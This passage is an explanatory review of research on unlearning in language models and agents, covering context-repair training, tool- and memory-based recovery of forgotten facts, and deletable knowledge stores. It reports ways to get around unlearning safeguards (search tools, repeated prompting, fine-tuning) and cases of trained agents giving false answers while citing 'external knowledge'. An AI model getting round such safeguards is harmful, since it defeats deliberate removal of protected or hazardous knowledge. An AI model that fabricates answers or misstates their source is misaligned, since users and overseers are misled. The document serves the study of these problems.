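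Peng and colleagues think the damage occurs because the penalty affects more than the question it targets. NPO lowers the probability of an answer, and this can persist even when the passage contains that answer. RMU distorts the activations for the forgotten words wherever they appear. UNDIAL gives the model an alternative output and does less harm to reading, but the model also forgets less, as its closed-book scores of 0.38 and 0.39 indicate.

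Their repair adds a third term to the usual two:

$$\mathcal{J}(w) = -\lambda_f L_f(S_f, w) + \lambda_r L_r(S_r, w) + \lambda_c\, C(S_f^{\text{ctx}}, w)$$

The first two terms play the same roles as in gradient difference. The set $S_f^{\text{ctx}}$ contains the forget questions together with passages that answer them, and each $\lambda$ sets the weight of its term. $C$ is the average, over these pairs of a question $q$ and a passage $c$, of

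$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p_w(\cdot \mid q, c)\,\|\,p_{\text{orig}}(\cdot \mid q, c)\big)$$

KL divergence measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another, and is zero when they are identical. Here it compares the next-word probabilities of the model being trained with those of a frozen copy of the original. Training therefore pushes the model to forget the answer when it sees only the question, and to respond as the original did when it also sees the passage.

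The repair brought open-book scores to at least 0.95 in every case in the table. It slightly weakened forgetting with NPO, where the closed-book score rose by 0.06 on both models. The results were similar on PISTOL, a collection of invented sales contracts between linked companies, although RMU reached only 0.80 on one of PISTOL's two forget sets.

These scores probably overstate how well the repair works, because the training used the same questions and passages as the main test. In one example that Peng and colleagues checked by hand, the repaired RMU model still answered correctly when they paraphrased the passage or stated facts from which the model had to put the answer together. With longer, noisier passages or contradictory ones, performance fell but stayed well above that of the unrepaired models. They did not test long documents, several documents at once, or models with more than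 8 billion parameters.

### A defect or a benefit

O'Brien and colleagues count a model's failure to use a supplied passage as a success, while Peng and colleagues count it as damage, because their purposes differ. Peng and colleagues are concerned with harmless but protected material, such as book chapters and personal records. Someone whose employment history has been erased from a model may later paste in their CV and ask for help with a job application. The law or the company's policy required the model to stop recalling that history, but nobody wanted it to become unable to read the CV. The same applies to a reader who supplies a chapter of a novel and asks for a summary.

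For hazardous knowledge, the developer may want the model to fail even when it is given the relevant text, because a search tool could otherwise supply what the weights lack. An open-book score near zero would then be the best result in the table, and the repair would undo that result.

Even there, the damage is a drawback, because hazardous knowledge usually has legitimate uses. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a company that keeps its model on its own servers could connect it to a restricted library only for trusted users, such as vaccine researchers. This requires a model that can read the library, so filtering suits it better than circuit breaking. If the company publishes the weights, it can't control what people put in the input. Impaired reading then offers some protection that filtering can't, for as long as the impairment lasts.

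Scrambling can also affect a model's answers to harmless questions close to the forbidden topic. *RA$^2$* (2026) presents an unlearning method meant to preserve this "forget-adjacent utility". A developer who wants a model to fail on hazardous passages has to check that it can still read a textbook chapter on how vaccines work. General benchmarks may contain too few questions close to the topic to reveal the loss.

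A developer can't tell from the closed-book score whether they have the result they want, whichever result that is. With RMU on Gemma, the score without the passage was 0.00 before the repair and 0.01 after it, while the score with the passage rose from 0.00 to 0.99.

### What an open-book score proves

A high open-book score shows that a model can find an answer in a passage that contains it. EleutherAI compares its test to perfect retrieval, with no noisy, misleading or contradictory results. A real system has to work out what to look for, find it among millions of documents and often combine information from several of them.

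A low open-book score is more informative. If a model fails when given a passage containing the answer, it is unlikely to do better when a search tool returns the same passage among irrelevant ones, unless some other wording gets past whatever blocks the model.

Small differences in reading can also grow over a longer task. Suppose one model finds and uses each document it needs correctly 90% of the time, a filtered model does so 85% of the time, and errors at different steps are independent. On a task that needs eight documents, the first succeeds $0.9^8 \approx 43\%$ of the time and the second $0.85^8 \approx 27\%$. Models that notice and correct their mistakes would do better, but a model without background knowledge might have more trouble noticing them. The filtered models' slight disadvantage in the open-book test could therefore matter more in practice than it appears to, but we can't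 determine from that test whether it does.

Several papers from 2026 examine parts of the harder task. *PRISMA* (2026) presents a system of cooperating models that answer questions from 21 million passages. It distinguishes tests that supply sufficient evidence from those in which the system must find it, where missing or noisy evidence can undermine the reasoning that follows. *Knowledge Integration Decay in Search-Augmented Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) tests how well a model uses documents once they have been retrieved. For most of its question sets, it tries each question eight times without retrieval and keeps only those that need a search. It then inserts the correct documents into the search results partway through the model's reasoning, so that any remaining failure cannot be due to the search.

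*REALHOP* (2026) reports that models can often answer questions from existing multi-step benchmarks without the evidence for one of the steps. A correct answer to such a question therefore doesn't establish that the model combined information from several documents. A removal test that uses these questions could overstate how well a model assembles retrieved knowledge. *REALHOP* offers a way to build questions that require every piece of evidence.

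*AgentHop* (2026) comes closest to testing the whole task. It tests 19 models on 1,011 questions whose answers are spread across networks of scientific papers that cite one another. Each model has seven tools and up to 20 turns to find and combine the information it needs, and it also answers every question closed-book. The difference between the two scores measures how much the tools add.

These tests concern ordinary models. The direct experiment would give a filtered model and an otherwise identical unfiltered model the same long search task and compare how much each gains. O'Brien and colleagues have published such pairs, but the models aren't suited to this experiment. They were trained to answer single questions, not to act as agents, and the stretches of text used in training were no longer than 2,048 tokens, which is shorter than many scientific papers.

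## Can an agent use tools to recover what its model has lost?

Researchers have come closer to the direct experiment by using unlearned models, which they can make from any model that already works as an agent. In *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) made small Qwen models forget facts about public figures and the Harry Potter books, then gave them search tools and measured how much of that knowledge the models recovered.

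In theory, an agent could use tools to recover much of what its model has lost. *Tool use is provably more scalable than in-weight memory* proves that the number of weights limits how many facts a model can memorise, whereas a simple lookup mechanism can recall any number of them. Unlearning a set of facts can leave that mechanism intact.

### An adversary who chooses the tools

In Chen and colleagues' threat model, a company makes a model forget something and then releases the weights. Another developer builds an agent around the model and picks its instructions, tools and documents. The unlearning fails if the agent's final answer reveals the forgotten material, whether it came from the weights or from a tool. For example, the company might suppress passages from copyrighted books, and the developer might build a writing assistant that finds a passage through web search and reproduces it.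 Chen and colleagues count a quotation with a citation as a failure only when the material must not appear at all.

The company in this scenario can't enforce an access boundary, because it doesn't control the tools. It can only change the weights.

The agents could search the web, open pages, search Wikipedia and query two local databases, one with passages from the Harry Potter books and one with summaries about public figures. They were instructed to use tools when unsure. A model that has forgotten something should be unsure more often, and unlearning did generally increase the share of forget-set questions on which the agents called a tool. After NPO, Qwen-3-4B called a tool on 76.6% of these questions.

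The RWKU test, which covered 100 public figures, scores how much of the correct answer appears in the reply:

$$\frac{\mathrm{LCS}(\hat{y}, y)}{|y|}$$

Here $y$ is the correct answer, $|y|$ is its length in words, $\hat{y}$ is the model's reply, and LCS is the length of the longest series of words that occurs in the same order in both. If the correct answer is "Portland, Maine" and the model replies "He was born in Maine", the reply scores 0.5, or 50 on the scale used below. Extra words never lower the score, which favors wordy replies.

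### Unlearned agents and untouched agents

On RWKU, NPO lowered Qwen-3-4B's score on the forget set from 57.7 to 44.6. With tools, the unlearned model scored 68.6, more than the original model had scored without them. Tools also raised the original model's score, to 74.6, so we have to compare the two models with tools to see what unlearning still achieves in an agent.

| Test and model | Method | Without tools: untouched → unlearned | Reduction | With tools: untouched → unlearned | Reduction |
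|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RWKU, Qwen-3-4B | Gradient ascent | 57.7 → 45.8 | 11.9 | 74.6 → 61.1 | 13.5 |
| RWKU, Qwen-3-4B | DPO | 57.7 → 51.1 | 6.6 | 74.6 → 67.1 | 7.5 |
| RWKU, Qwen-3-4B | Refusal training | 57.7 → 42.9 | 14.8 | 74.6 → 67.5 | 7.1 |
| RWKU, Qwen-3-4B | NPO | 57.7 → 44.6 | 13.1 | 74.6 → 68.6 | 6.0 |
| RWKU, Qwen-2.5-7B | NPO | 49.3 → 35.1 | 14.2 | 67.6 → 61.7 | 5.9 |
| RWKU, Qwen-3-8B | NPO | 58.2 → 28.3 | 29.9 | 86.7 → 86.0 | 0.7 |
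| MUSE books, Qwen-3-4B | NPO | 37.9 → 9.7 | 28.2 | 43.3 → 29.8 | 13.5 |
| MUSE books, Qwen-2.5-7B | NPO | 17.7 → 10.0 | 7.7 | 34.9 → 32.9 | 2.0 |

DPO (direct preference optimization) trains the model to prefer an invented answer to the real one. Its small reduction remained in full when the model had tools, as did the reduction from gradient ascent. About half of the reduction from refusal training remained, and slightly less than half of the reduction from NPO on the same model. The largest reduction in the table, 29.9 points on Qwen-3-8B, almost disappeared with tools. How much a model forgets when tested alone therefore poorly predicts how much an agent built on it will forget.

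The surviving reductions also depend on the form of the question. After gradient ascent, the agent scored 39.8 on direct questions, about half the untouched agent's 79.8, but on adversarially worded questions the two agents scored 74.2 and 74.1. After refusal training, the agent scored 41.7 on direct questions but 73.2 on fill-in-the-blank questions, where the untouched agent scored 62.5. Peng and colleagues found that gradient ascent can stop a model from reading about a forgotten topic, but such damage should have lowered the adversarial scores too. It seems more likely that these agents could find the answers and had learned to respond badly to one form of question.

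Some of the increase could also come from the agent's instructions and format rather than its tools. Chen and colleagues checked this by running the agents with the tools switched off. The untouched model then scored 62.2 and the NPO model 45.8, a gap of 16.4 points, compared with 6.0 when the tools were on.

We can compare that loss with what independent substitutes would produce. Suppose either source is enough, the tools fail at a rate $f$, and the scores without tools are $a$ before unlearning and $b$ after it. The reduction that remains with tools is

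$$[1 - f(1-a)] - [1 - f(1-b)] = f(a-b)$$

The untouched agent's scores imply that $f$ is $(100 - 74.6)/(100 - 62.2)$, or about 0.67, so 11 of the 16.4 points should have remained, but only 6.0 did. The tools may have covered the forgotten facts particularly well, or the unlearned agent may have searched more often. The estimate is rough because the scores measure word overlap, not the share of questions answered correctly.

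Agents sometimes recovered answers that their tools hadn't returned. When Chen and colleagues asked one unlearned model where Stephen King was born, it replied that Robert Louis Stevenson was born in Edinburgh. When the same model ran as an agent, it searched, reported that the results didn't give a birthplace, and then correctly answered Portland, Maine, "based on general knowledge". The fact was evidently still in its weights. Switching to the agent format without tools added only 1.2 points on average, so the format alone rarely has this effect. Search results on a related subject may help the model recall the fact.

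### Training the agent not to look

Chen and colleagues then added a second stage of training, and they call the two stages together Agentic Tool Unlearning. The second stage trains the model not to use its tools to find the forgotten material. It leaves the model able to use every tool, unlike ToolDelete, which Cheng and Amiri introduced in *Tool Unlearning for Tool-Augmented LLMs* (2025).

The model trains in a simulated agent, and another language model, Qwen-2.5-7B, scores each complete run, including the tool calls and their results. On a forget-set question, a refusal or an uninformative answer earns 1 point, and an ambiguous answer that doesn't clearly reveal the target earns 0.3. The model loses 0.5 points for seeking the target without exposing it, 1 point if information about the target appears anywhere in the run, and 2 points if the final answer states or paraphrases the target.

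The scoring reverses on retain-set questions. A correct and helpful answer earns 1 point, a partly correct answer earns 0.5, and an unclear answer earns 0. A wrong answer or an irrelevant tool call loses 0.5 points, and a needless refusal or serious fabrication loses 1. These questions include 80 tasks with eight unrelated tools, such as a calendar and a retail order system, so the model can't score well by giving up tools.

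The model makes four attempts at each question. The advantage of attempt $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}$$

where $R_i$ is its score, and the mean and standard deviation cover all four. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Suppose the attempts score 1, −0.5, −1 and −2. The refusal has an advantage of about 1.5. The attempt that looked for the target without exposing it also has a slightly positive advantage, about 0.1, because the last two were worse. If all four attempts reveal the answer, they score the same and the model learns nothing from them. Chen and colleagues therefore try to include at least two safe answers and two attempts without tools in each group on RWKU.

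The second stage lowered the agents' scores on the forget set in every case:

| Test and model | Untouched agent | After NPO | After the second stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| RWKU, Qwen-3-4B | 74.6 | 68.6 | 47.5 |
| RWKU, Qwen-2.5-7B | 67.6 | 61.7 | 41.5 |
| RWKU, Qwen-3-8B | 86.7 | 86.0 | 33.8 |
| MUSE books, Qwen-3-4B | 43.3 | 29.8 | 15.8 |
| MUSE books, Qwen-2.5-7B | 34.9 | 32.9 | 22.4 |

On Qwen-3-4B, the other three unlearning methods ended between 51.6 and 53.9. The side effects were mixed. After NPO and the second stage, Qwen-3-4B's score on related facts it should have kept fell from 60.6 to 55.8, while Qwen-3-8B's rose from 80.7 to 85.7. On 40 tasks with unfamiliar tools, accuracy was 80.0% in the original model, 92.5% before the second stage and 87.5% after it.

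### Removal or restraint?

The second stage removed hardly anything from the weights. With the tools switched off, the agent scored 45.8 before this stage and 45.1 after it. The information was still available through the tools, and the agent still called a tool on 63.6% of forget-set questions, but tool use now added only 2.4 points to its score, down from 22.8. In the terms used earlier, the training acted on the agent's willingness to find and report the answer, so it is better described as learned restraint than as removal.

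An agent that holds back the right answer may give a false or nonsensical one instead. When Chen and colleagues asked one agent who wrote *The Lurking Fear and Other Stories*, its search returned a film title that included the name of the correct author, H. P. Lovecraft. The agent answered Ramsey Campbell and added that "external knowledge" confirmed this. Another agent had to complete Stephen King's nickname, "King of ___", and wrote "abilia" instead of "Horror". On forget-set questions, false or nonsensical answers earn the same reward as a plain refusal, though a refusal would be better for the user.

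Simpler ways of teaching restraint reduced the agent score less than the full method did. Training the NPO model to give fixed refusals lowered its score from 68.6 to 59.9, and a version of DPO that used complete agent runs lowered it to 58.1. Both preserved related facts better than the full method and took less time.

The method's success also depends on the model that does the scoring. Two people independently scored 72 runs and agreed on all but one. Qwen-2.5-7B matched their scores on 63.9% of the runs, and the newer Qwen3-8B on 41.7%. When Chen and colleagues used Qwen3-8B to score the training runs instead, the agent ended at 60.0, so more than half of the improvement disappeared.

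Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the agent may still leak part of an answer when a tool's results are explicit or unlike those in training. Replacing several search tools with others of the same kind made little difference (the score was 46.7), but they didn't test agents with long-term memories or groups of cooperating agents. Repeatedly or forcefully prompting the agent to retrieve information can weaken its restraint, although the trained agent still reveals less than one without the second stage. Only one small test kept some questions out of the training. On its 19 questions about Stephen King, the score fell from 52.6 to 36.8. They suggest adding access controls to the tools and monitors that detect an agent looking for the target.

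Chen and colleagues' threat model also leaves out further training, which anyone with the released weights can do. Deeb and Roger recovered most of the supposedly unlearned facts this way. Restraint learned in 128 training steps might be just as easy to reverse, but Chen and colleagues didn't test this.

### Adding a memory

Lin and colleagues built a benchmark called AUBench to test an agent's weights, memory and tools both separately and together. They define how recoverable the forgotten material is by the worst case:

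$$\mathrm{Rec}_f(\mathcal{A}) = \sup_{c,\,\alpha}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[S_f(\tau_{\mathcal{A}}(x; c, \alpha))\big]$$

In this formula, $\mathcal{A}$ is the agent and $x$ is a question about the forgotten material. The condition $c$ determines which components the agent may use, and $\alpha$ is a permitted way of prompting it and using its tools. $\tau$ is the full record of the run, and $S_f$ measures how much of the forgotten material the run recovers. The formula averages $S_f$ over the questions ($\mathbb{E}$) for each combination of $c$ and $\alpha$, then takes the highest average ($\sup$). Unlearning succeeds if this number stays below one chosen threshold and the loss of performance on everything else stays below another.

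This definition suits a composite system because a low score in one condition can't make up for a high score in another. It applies only within a declared access boundary. The experiments measure less than the definition requires, since Lin and colleagues tried only one way of using the agent in each of four conditions and scored only the final answers. The worst-case score is therefore at least as high as the highest score they found.

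They used TOFU's invented authors, and the models had to forget ten of them. The memory was Mem0, a program that stores short records and adds the most relevant ones to the model's input. The search tool searched a fixed local collection of web pages. One of the unlearning methods, KL minimisation, lowers the probability of the forget-set answers while keeping the model's predictions on the retain set close to the original model's. Each table cell gives the forget-set score and then the retain-set score, both measured by word overlap with the correct answer.

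| Model and method | Model alone | With memory | With search | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, untouched | 49.8 / 50.2 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Llama-3.1-8B, gradient difference | 43.5 / 48.7 | 44.7 / 69.7 | 16.4 / 24.8 | 18.8 / 26.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, KL | 47.9 / 50.4 | 45.9 / 71.2 | 16.9 / 24.8 | 19.1 / 28.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, NPO | 27.0 / 34.4 | 32.1 / 46.9 | 14.5 / 15.2 | 15.8 / 23.3 |
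| Qwen3-8B, untouched | 43.6 / 43.4 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen3-8B, gradient difference | 20.9 / 32.0 | 22.0 / 52.6 | 4.1 / 5.3 | 14.5 / 45.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, KL | 16.8 / 19.1 | 30.1 / 48.8 | 14.9 / 18.7 | 36.9 / 63.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, NPO | 21.9 / 24.7 | 27.5 / 51.6 | 10.7 / 15.1 | 18.3 / 52.8 |

On Qwen3-8B, KL had the lowest forget-set score of the three methods when the model worked alone, and the highest in the complete agent. Lin and colleagues conclude that forgetting in the model doesn't reliably predict forgetting in the agent. The search tool contributed almost nothing to KL's change in rank, because the complete agent called it on just one of the 200 forget-set questions. KL had also done the most general damage, cutting the retain-set score from 43.4 to 19.1. Much of the rise in its forget-set score may therefore have come from the damaged model writing normal answers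 again once it had text to work from.

Search alone lowered the scores on both sets for every model and method, which doesn't look like selective forgetting. Qwen3-8B left between 24% and 58% of the questions unanswered. Llama-3.1-8B nearly always answered, but badly. In one example, Qwen3-8B was asked about an author named Raven Marais and described the childhood of another author, Simon Makoni. Lin and colleagues tested the untouched models only without memory or tools, so we can't tell whether unlearning caused these failures or the agent would have used the search tool just as badly without unlearning.

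### Did the stores contain the forgotten facts?

The paper is inconsistent about whether the memory and the web pages cover the forgotten authors. According to a figure caption, they "contain no record of the forget entity". But in the section on building the benchmark, Lin and colleagues describe a collection that covers all 200 authors and 4,000 facts, which would include the ten forgotten authors. When discussing their results, they also refer to memory restoring access to the forgotten knowledge.

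The scores fit the caption better. KL barely changed Llama-3.1-8B, which scored about the same on both sets without memory. Adding memory raised its retain-set score by 20.8 points and lowered its forget-set score by 2.0, but both should have risen by a similar amount if the memory had covered both sets equally well. Across all six unlearned models, memory added 21.9 points on the retain set and 4.0 on the forget set. The complete Qwen3-8B agents with gradient difference and KL also said they had no information, or something similar, in reply to 9.5% and 7.5% of forget-set questions, respectively, but to at most 0.3% of retain-set questions.

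In one contrary example, an answer generated with memory correctly mentioned that Raven Marais's mother was a zoologist, which the model alone had left out. The memory may have contained that fact, or the added text may have helped the model recall it from its weights.

If the caption is right, the rise from 16.8 to 36.9 can't have come from an agent finding forgotten facts in its memory. It would reflect suppressed knowledge, better guesses or more fluent writing. The AUBench results would then provide little evidence about recovery through tools, and the main evidence for it would be Chen and colleagues' experiments, whose databases did cover the forgotten subjects.

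AUBench's memory also stays fixed during the test. A working agent's memory would change, which can lead to a problem that *Agentic Unlearning* (2026) describes as "backflow". After someone deletes a fact from memory, the model may produce it again from its weights, and the agent then saves it as a new record. An agent could save an answer from a web search in the same way, so a single search could leave a lasting copy.

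### Tools that compute

Search tools return what somebody has already written down. A code interpreter runs a program that the model writes, so it can produce answers that nobody has recorded. Tools might therefore replace a lost skill as well as lost facts.

Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, prove that tools can extend what a model can do. They imagine a problem whose solution includes the output of a function that looks random, a string of $m$ binary digits. A model with a tool that computes the function gets the string for certain, while a model without it has to guess. If $p$ is the probability of a correct solution with the tool, the probability without it is

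$$p \times 2^{-m}$$

which is practically zero for a long string. They also make a more practical argument about length. A program that checks ten million numbers takes a few dozen tokens to write, but a model that worked through the checks in words would run out of space. Likewise, one call to a standard program library solves a large system of equations that would take pages of working.

Lin and Xu trained Qwen3-8B to use a Python interpreter and compared it with the ordinary text-only model on 512 hard mathematics problems, allowing 256 attempts at each. Of these problems, 15.4% were solved only by the model with the interpreter and 1.8% only by the text-only model. The interpreter model was ahead by about nine percentage points even on the most abstract problems, where it used code to test conjectures. Some of this advantage may come from the extra training. Neither model had unlearned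 anything, so the experiment measures what an interpreter adds to an intact model.

Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing recovery in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* They made three small models forget 20 well-known algorithms, one at a time, including Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Each model then had to write a program for a problem that called for the missing algorithm, and the program had to run fast enough to rule out cruder methods. The models could run and revise their code in a Python interpreter, and they made 128 attempts per algorithm at each of three levels of help.

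| Model | Original, no hints | Unlearned, no hints | Unlearned, general hint | Unlearned, step-by-step description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 80.7% | 30.1% | 38.8% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 38.0% | 6.6% | 13.3% | 46.6% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 80.3% | 35.2% | 40.5% | 73.2% |

Nine of the 20 algorithms were never recovered by any model without hints, including the Moore voting algorithm, which finds the majority item in a list. Qwen3-4B-Thinking solved the Moore voting problems in 96.1% of attempts before unlearning, in none afterwards, and in all when it was then given a step-by-step description. The interpreter could run the model's programs and reveal errors, but it couldn't supply the missing idea. When a description in ordinary language supplied it, the models still had enough programming skill to turn it into code. A search tool that found such a description would probably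 have worked too.

Making a model forget a method achieves little when the method is easy to work out. The models needed no description of simple algorithms. Qwen3-4B-Thinking, for example, still solved 96.1% of the problems that called for Kadane's algorithm, which finds the run of consecutive numbers with the largest sum.

Every model in this experiment had the interpreter, so we can't tell how much the interpreter contributed. A score of zero also doesn't prove that a model has lost the knowledge. In a separate test, Zhao and colleagues left the original models' weights unchanged but blocked the models from writing the names of algorithms. Qwen3-4B-Thinking and Gemma-4-12B then failed every time on two of the 20 algorithms, although they had previously succeeded in at least 69.5% of attempts. The success rates of two larger models, with 27 and 31 billion parameters, fell less, and these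 models still solved some of the problems for those two algorithms. A stronger model with the same interpreter might therefore reinvent more of what it had lost.

Developers can also try to remove a broader skill. *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention* (2025) tests ways to remove a model's ability to solve school mathematics problems while keeping its ability to write Python, and the reverse. A model that had lost only the mathematics might recover some of it by writing programs to do the calculations, but one that had lost its programming skill couldn't use an interpreter this way. The two skills are also hard to separate. With one of the methods, disabling just 0.01% of the model's neurons to remove programming made the model produce nonsense.

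Simulators should have similar limits. A simulator can predict how a design would behave, but somebody has to propose the design and interpret the result. The simulator could still do a large part of the work if the model can try thousands of designs and keep the best. A specialist scientific model could go further, because it may generate the designs itself.

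## Can knowledge be kept in a store and deleted from there?

In the experiments so far, researchers removed knowledge from a model's weights, and a store or a search tool often restored it. A developer could instead keep sensitive knowledge only in a store. The capability would then depend on the stored record, so deleting that record or locking the store would remove the capability without harming the rest of the model. This plan fails if the weights have learned the knowledge anyway, or if another record can replace the missing one.

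### Models that look up their facts

A limited-memory language model learns during training to query a database for facts instead of memorising them. Each entry links a subject, a relation and a value, such as "Geri Halliwell – famous for – Spice Girls". To look up a fact, the model writes a query, a search program finds the closest entry, and the model continues its text from the returned value. The released version is small, with 382 million parameters, and its database holds 54.6 million entries.

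Raeesi and Roed (2026), in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, checked where the answer comes from when a model still gives a fact that was deleted from its database. They asked each question with the database intact, with the fact deleted, and with the fact deleted and lookups switched off. A correct answer without lookups must come from the weights. Each deletion also removed every version of the fact that used another name for its subject, relation or value.

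In 12,228 such tests, the deleted answer came from the weights only 0.11% of the time. With lookups on, the result depended on what else was in the database. Besides the released database, Raeesi and Roed built small databases about countries, politicians and sports, in four versions.

| Database | Correct before deletion | Correct after deletion, lookups on |
|---|---|---|
| Released database | about 46% | 0.7% |
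| Plain facts | about 33% | 3.7% |
| Facts stored under alternative names | about 33% | 6.2% |
| Extra entries on the same subjects with other answers | about 46% | 7.2% |
| Extra entries that lead to the same answers | about 33% | 13.6% |

In the last row, about two fifths of the original accuracy survived. For example, after "United States – capital – Washington, D.C." was deleted, the search returned "Government of United States – seat of government – Washington, D.C." Raeesi and Roed conclude that how complete a deletion is depends mainly on the database administrator.

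The search settings probably made the problem worse, because the program returned the nearest entry even when none was similar enough to the query. Some correct answers may therefore be luck. If a sports database loses the entry for Michael Jordan's sport, the nearest remaining entry could easily be about another basketball player.

The 0.11% doesn't fully establish that the weights hold no trace of the deleted facts, either. With lookups off, the model receives "unknown" in reply to its query, and a model trained to rely on its database may repeat that even if it retains some trace of the fact. A harder test would be to retrain the model on some of the deleted facts and test it on the rest, as Deeb and Roger did with unlearned models.

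### Classifiers with a deletable memory

*Models Designed to Forget* (Laguna, da Silva Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to image classifiers. Its system, MUNKEY, keeps a memory with an entry for every training image. Each entry holds two lists of numbers, a key and a token. A fixed encoder computes the key from the image, and training adjusts the token to hold whatever is particular to that image. To classify a new image, MUNKEY finds the four entries whose keys are most similar to the new image's key, runs the classifier with each of their tokens, and averages the results. Deleting a training image means deleting its entry.

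The difficulty is getting the particulars into the memory rather than the weights. During training, the system randomly hides either the image or the token, so that the classifier can't depend on one alone. It also sometimes replaces an image's token with those of its neighbours, because a new image will have no token of its own.

Laguna and colleagues tested deletion with a membership inference attack, which uses a model's outputs to guess whether the model was trained on a given image. A score of 50 is no better than chance. They deleted a random tenth of the training images from a collection of skin-disease photographs and compared each system with one retrained without those images. For comparison, they attached an editable memory to an ordinary classifier and tried a version of MUNKEY that used the encoder's keys directly, without learned tokens.

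| Design | Attack score: after deletion / retrained | Accuracy on the deleted images: after deletion / retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier with a memory attached | 61.5 / 49.3 | 100% / 75.5% |
| Keys without learned tokens | 61.8 / 48.3 | 99.3% / 80.1% |
| MUNKEY | 52.2 / 50.5 | 84.1% / 80.1% |

The ordinary classifier still recognised every deleted image because it had also learned them in its weights. Attaching a store to a model does not move the model's knowledge into the store.

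Deletion in MUNKEY took almost no time, while the unlearning methods took between 23 seconds and five minutes on the same images. The encoder may still retain information about a deleted image if it was trained on that image. To rule this out, Laguna and colleagues trained an encoder on a separate fifth of the data. Deletion still worked about as well, but accuracy on new images fell from about 81% to 74%.

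MUNKEY removes the trace of particular images but keeps the skill of diagnosing skin diseases, which is what a patient who withdraws consent would want. Removing a capability would require the opposite result on the deleted images, a score near chance.

### An assistant that can drop part of a conversation

A language model also keeps a temporary memory of the current conversation. It stores a key and a value for each piece of text as a row, and its attention mechanism later computes how much weight to give each row. Ramesh (2026), in *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?*, modified Google's Gemma 3 to record which exchange each row came from. If a user mentions buying a bicycle and later asks the assistant to forget it, the system can find the rows for that exchange and exclude them.

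It does this with a gate, which gives each row $i$ a coefficient $\alpha_i$ and changes its attention weight $a_i$ to

$$\tilde{a}_i = m\,\frac{a_i\alpha_i}{\sum_j a_j\alpha_j}, \qquad m = \sum_j a_j$$

where the sums cover the rows from the older part of the conversation. Suppose three rows each have weight 0.2 and the coefficients are 0.5, 0 and 0.5. The new weights are 0.3, 0 and 0.3, so the second row drops out while the total stays at 0.6. After a deletion, the system recalculates the coefficients for the remaining rows.

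The remaining rows can still carry traces of the deleted exchange, because the model computed the later ones while that exchange was present. Ramesh therefore compared the edit with a rebuild, in which the model reads the conversation again without the exchange. In 96 long conversations, the assistant disclosed the deleted answer in 15 after the edit, in 13 after a rebuild, and in 54 when it had only been told to forget. A rebuilt assistant can still give the answer if the remaining text or its general knowledge supplies it.

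A membership attack did find a difference between memory edited to remove a record and memory that had never held it. The attack beat chance on each of 16 records, typically scoring 0.67, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When Ramesh pooled the records, the score was only 0.517, so the pooled score alone would have hidden the leak. In a smaller test, the edit made the deleted answer less likely than if the assistant had never heard it, and an unusually low probability can also reveal a deletion.

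For now, the rebuild is also much faster than the edit. In a timing test on short records, an unoptimised version of the edit took about 25 seconds, while the unmodified Gemma took 0.7 seconds to reprocess the shortened conversation. An operator who still has the transcript can delete the exchange and run the model on the rest.

### Copies that outlive the record

Long-term agent memory is harder to clean, because the model writes much of it. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) describes a test run in which a model wrote 967 memories from 2,795 conversation turns. Such memories can draw on earlier ones. Deleted text can also survive in unused space in the database file and in backups. One version of Mem0, the memory program used in AUBench, copied the text of each deleted memory into a history table.

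According to the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026), most systems that "forget" only rank old memories lower, so the right query can still retrieve them. In systems that let users delete a memory, the summaries and embeddings made from it remain. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text so that a search program can compare it with other texts. *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026) tests several depths of deletion. The shallowest erases the original text but keeps its embedding and summary, so a search can still match a question to the record.

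One remedy is to record the sources of every summary. A deletion method in *AfterDeleteBench* (2026) uses this information to withdraw each summary that drew on the deleted record. If other sources remain, it writes a new summary from them.

Source tracking can't find messages that imply a secret without having been derived from it. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *MemCut*, wrote 456 secrets into long simulated conversations to test this. For example, a contract names a firm, a filing names the firm's owner, and a dinner record names the owner's spouse. Together they link the spouse to the contract, although no message says so. If $D$ is the set of messages that state a secret and $\mathcal{S}$ the collection of minimal sets of other messages that imply it, a deletion $X$ succeeds when

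$$D \subseteq X \quad\text{and}\quad X \cap S \neq \varnothing \text{ for every } S \in \mathcal{S}$$

The second condition describes a cut set, as in fault-tree analysis. Each secret had about 16 such minimal sets, but breaking them all usually took deleting only three well-chosen messages, and never more than five.

Zhang and colleagues tested recovery in two ways. They let the assistant search its own memory to answer a question, and they gave the same model all the surviving evidence directly. In the simplest memory design, which stores and searches individual messages, deleting only the messages that stated the secret reduced the assistant's success from 91–95% to 57–60%. The model still succeeded 96–99% of the time when given the evidence directly. A language model then chose ten more messages to delete, out of twenty suggested by a search. After that, the assistant found the secret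 8–11% of the time, but the model given the surviving evidence still found it 41–46% of the time. A developer who tested only the assistant would greatly overestimate how much it had forgotten, especially if someone later connected a better search program.

These percentages aren't estimates of how often ordinary secrets survive, because Zhang and colleagues deliberately left evidence pointing to every secret. Someone looking for a secret would also have to find that evidence first.

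### Backflow

Even after facts are completely deleted from memory, the model can restore them there from its weights, a process called backflow. *Agentic Unlearning* proposes Synchronized Backflow Unlearning, which cleans the memory first and then the weights, so that deleted records can't influence the training.

The memory path first adds the record's identifier to a blocklist that every search checks. The system then follows a graph of which items came from which to find the summaries, reflections and other entries that depend on the record. Each shared entry has a counter that tracks how many items it is linked to. The system lowers this counter and deletes the entry if the count reaches zero. It marks reflections as outdated, then deletes the record and its embedding. The system rebuilds the search index once the blocklist passes 100 entries.

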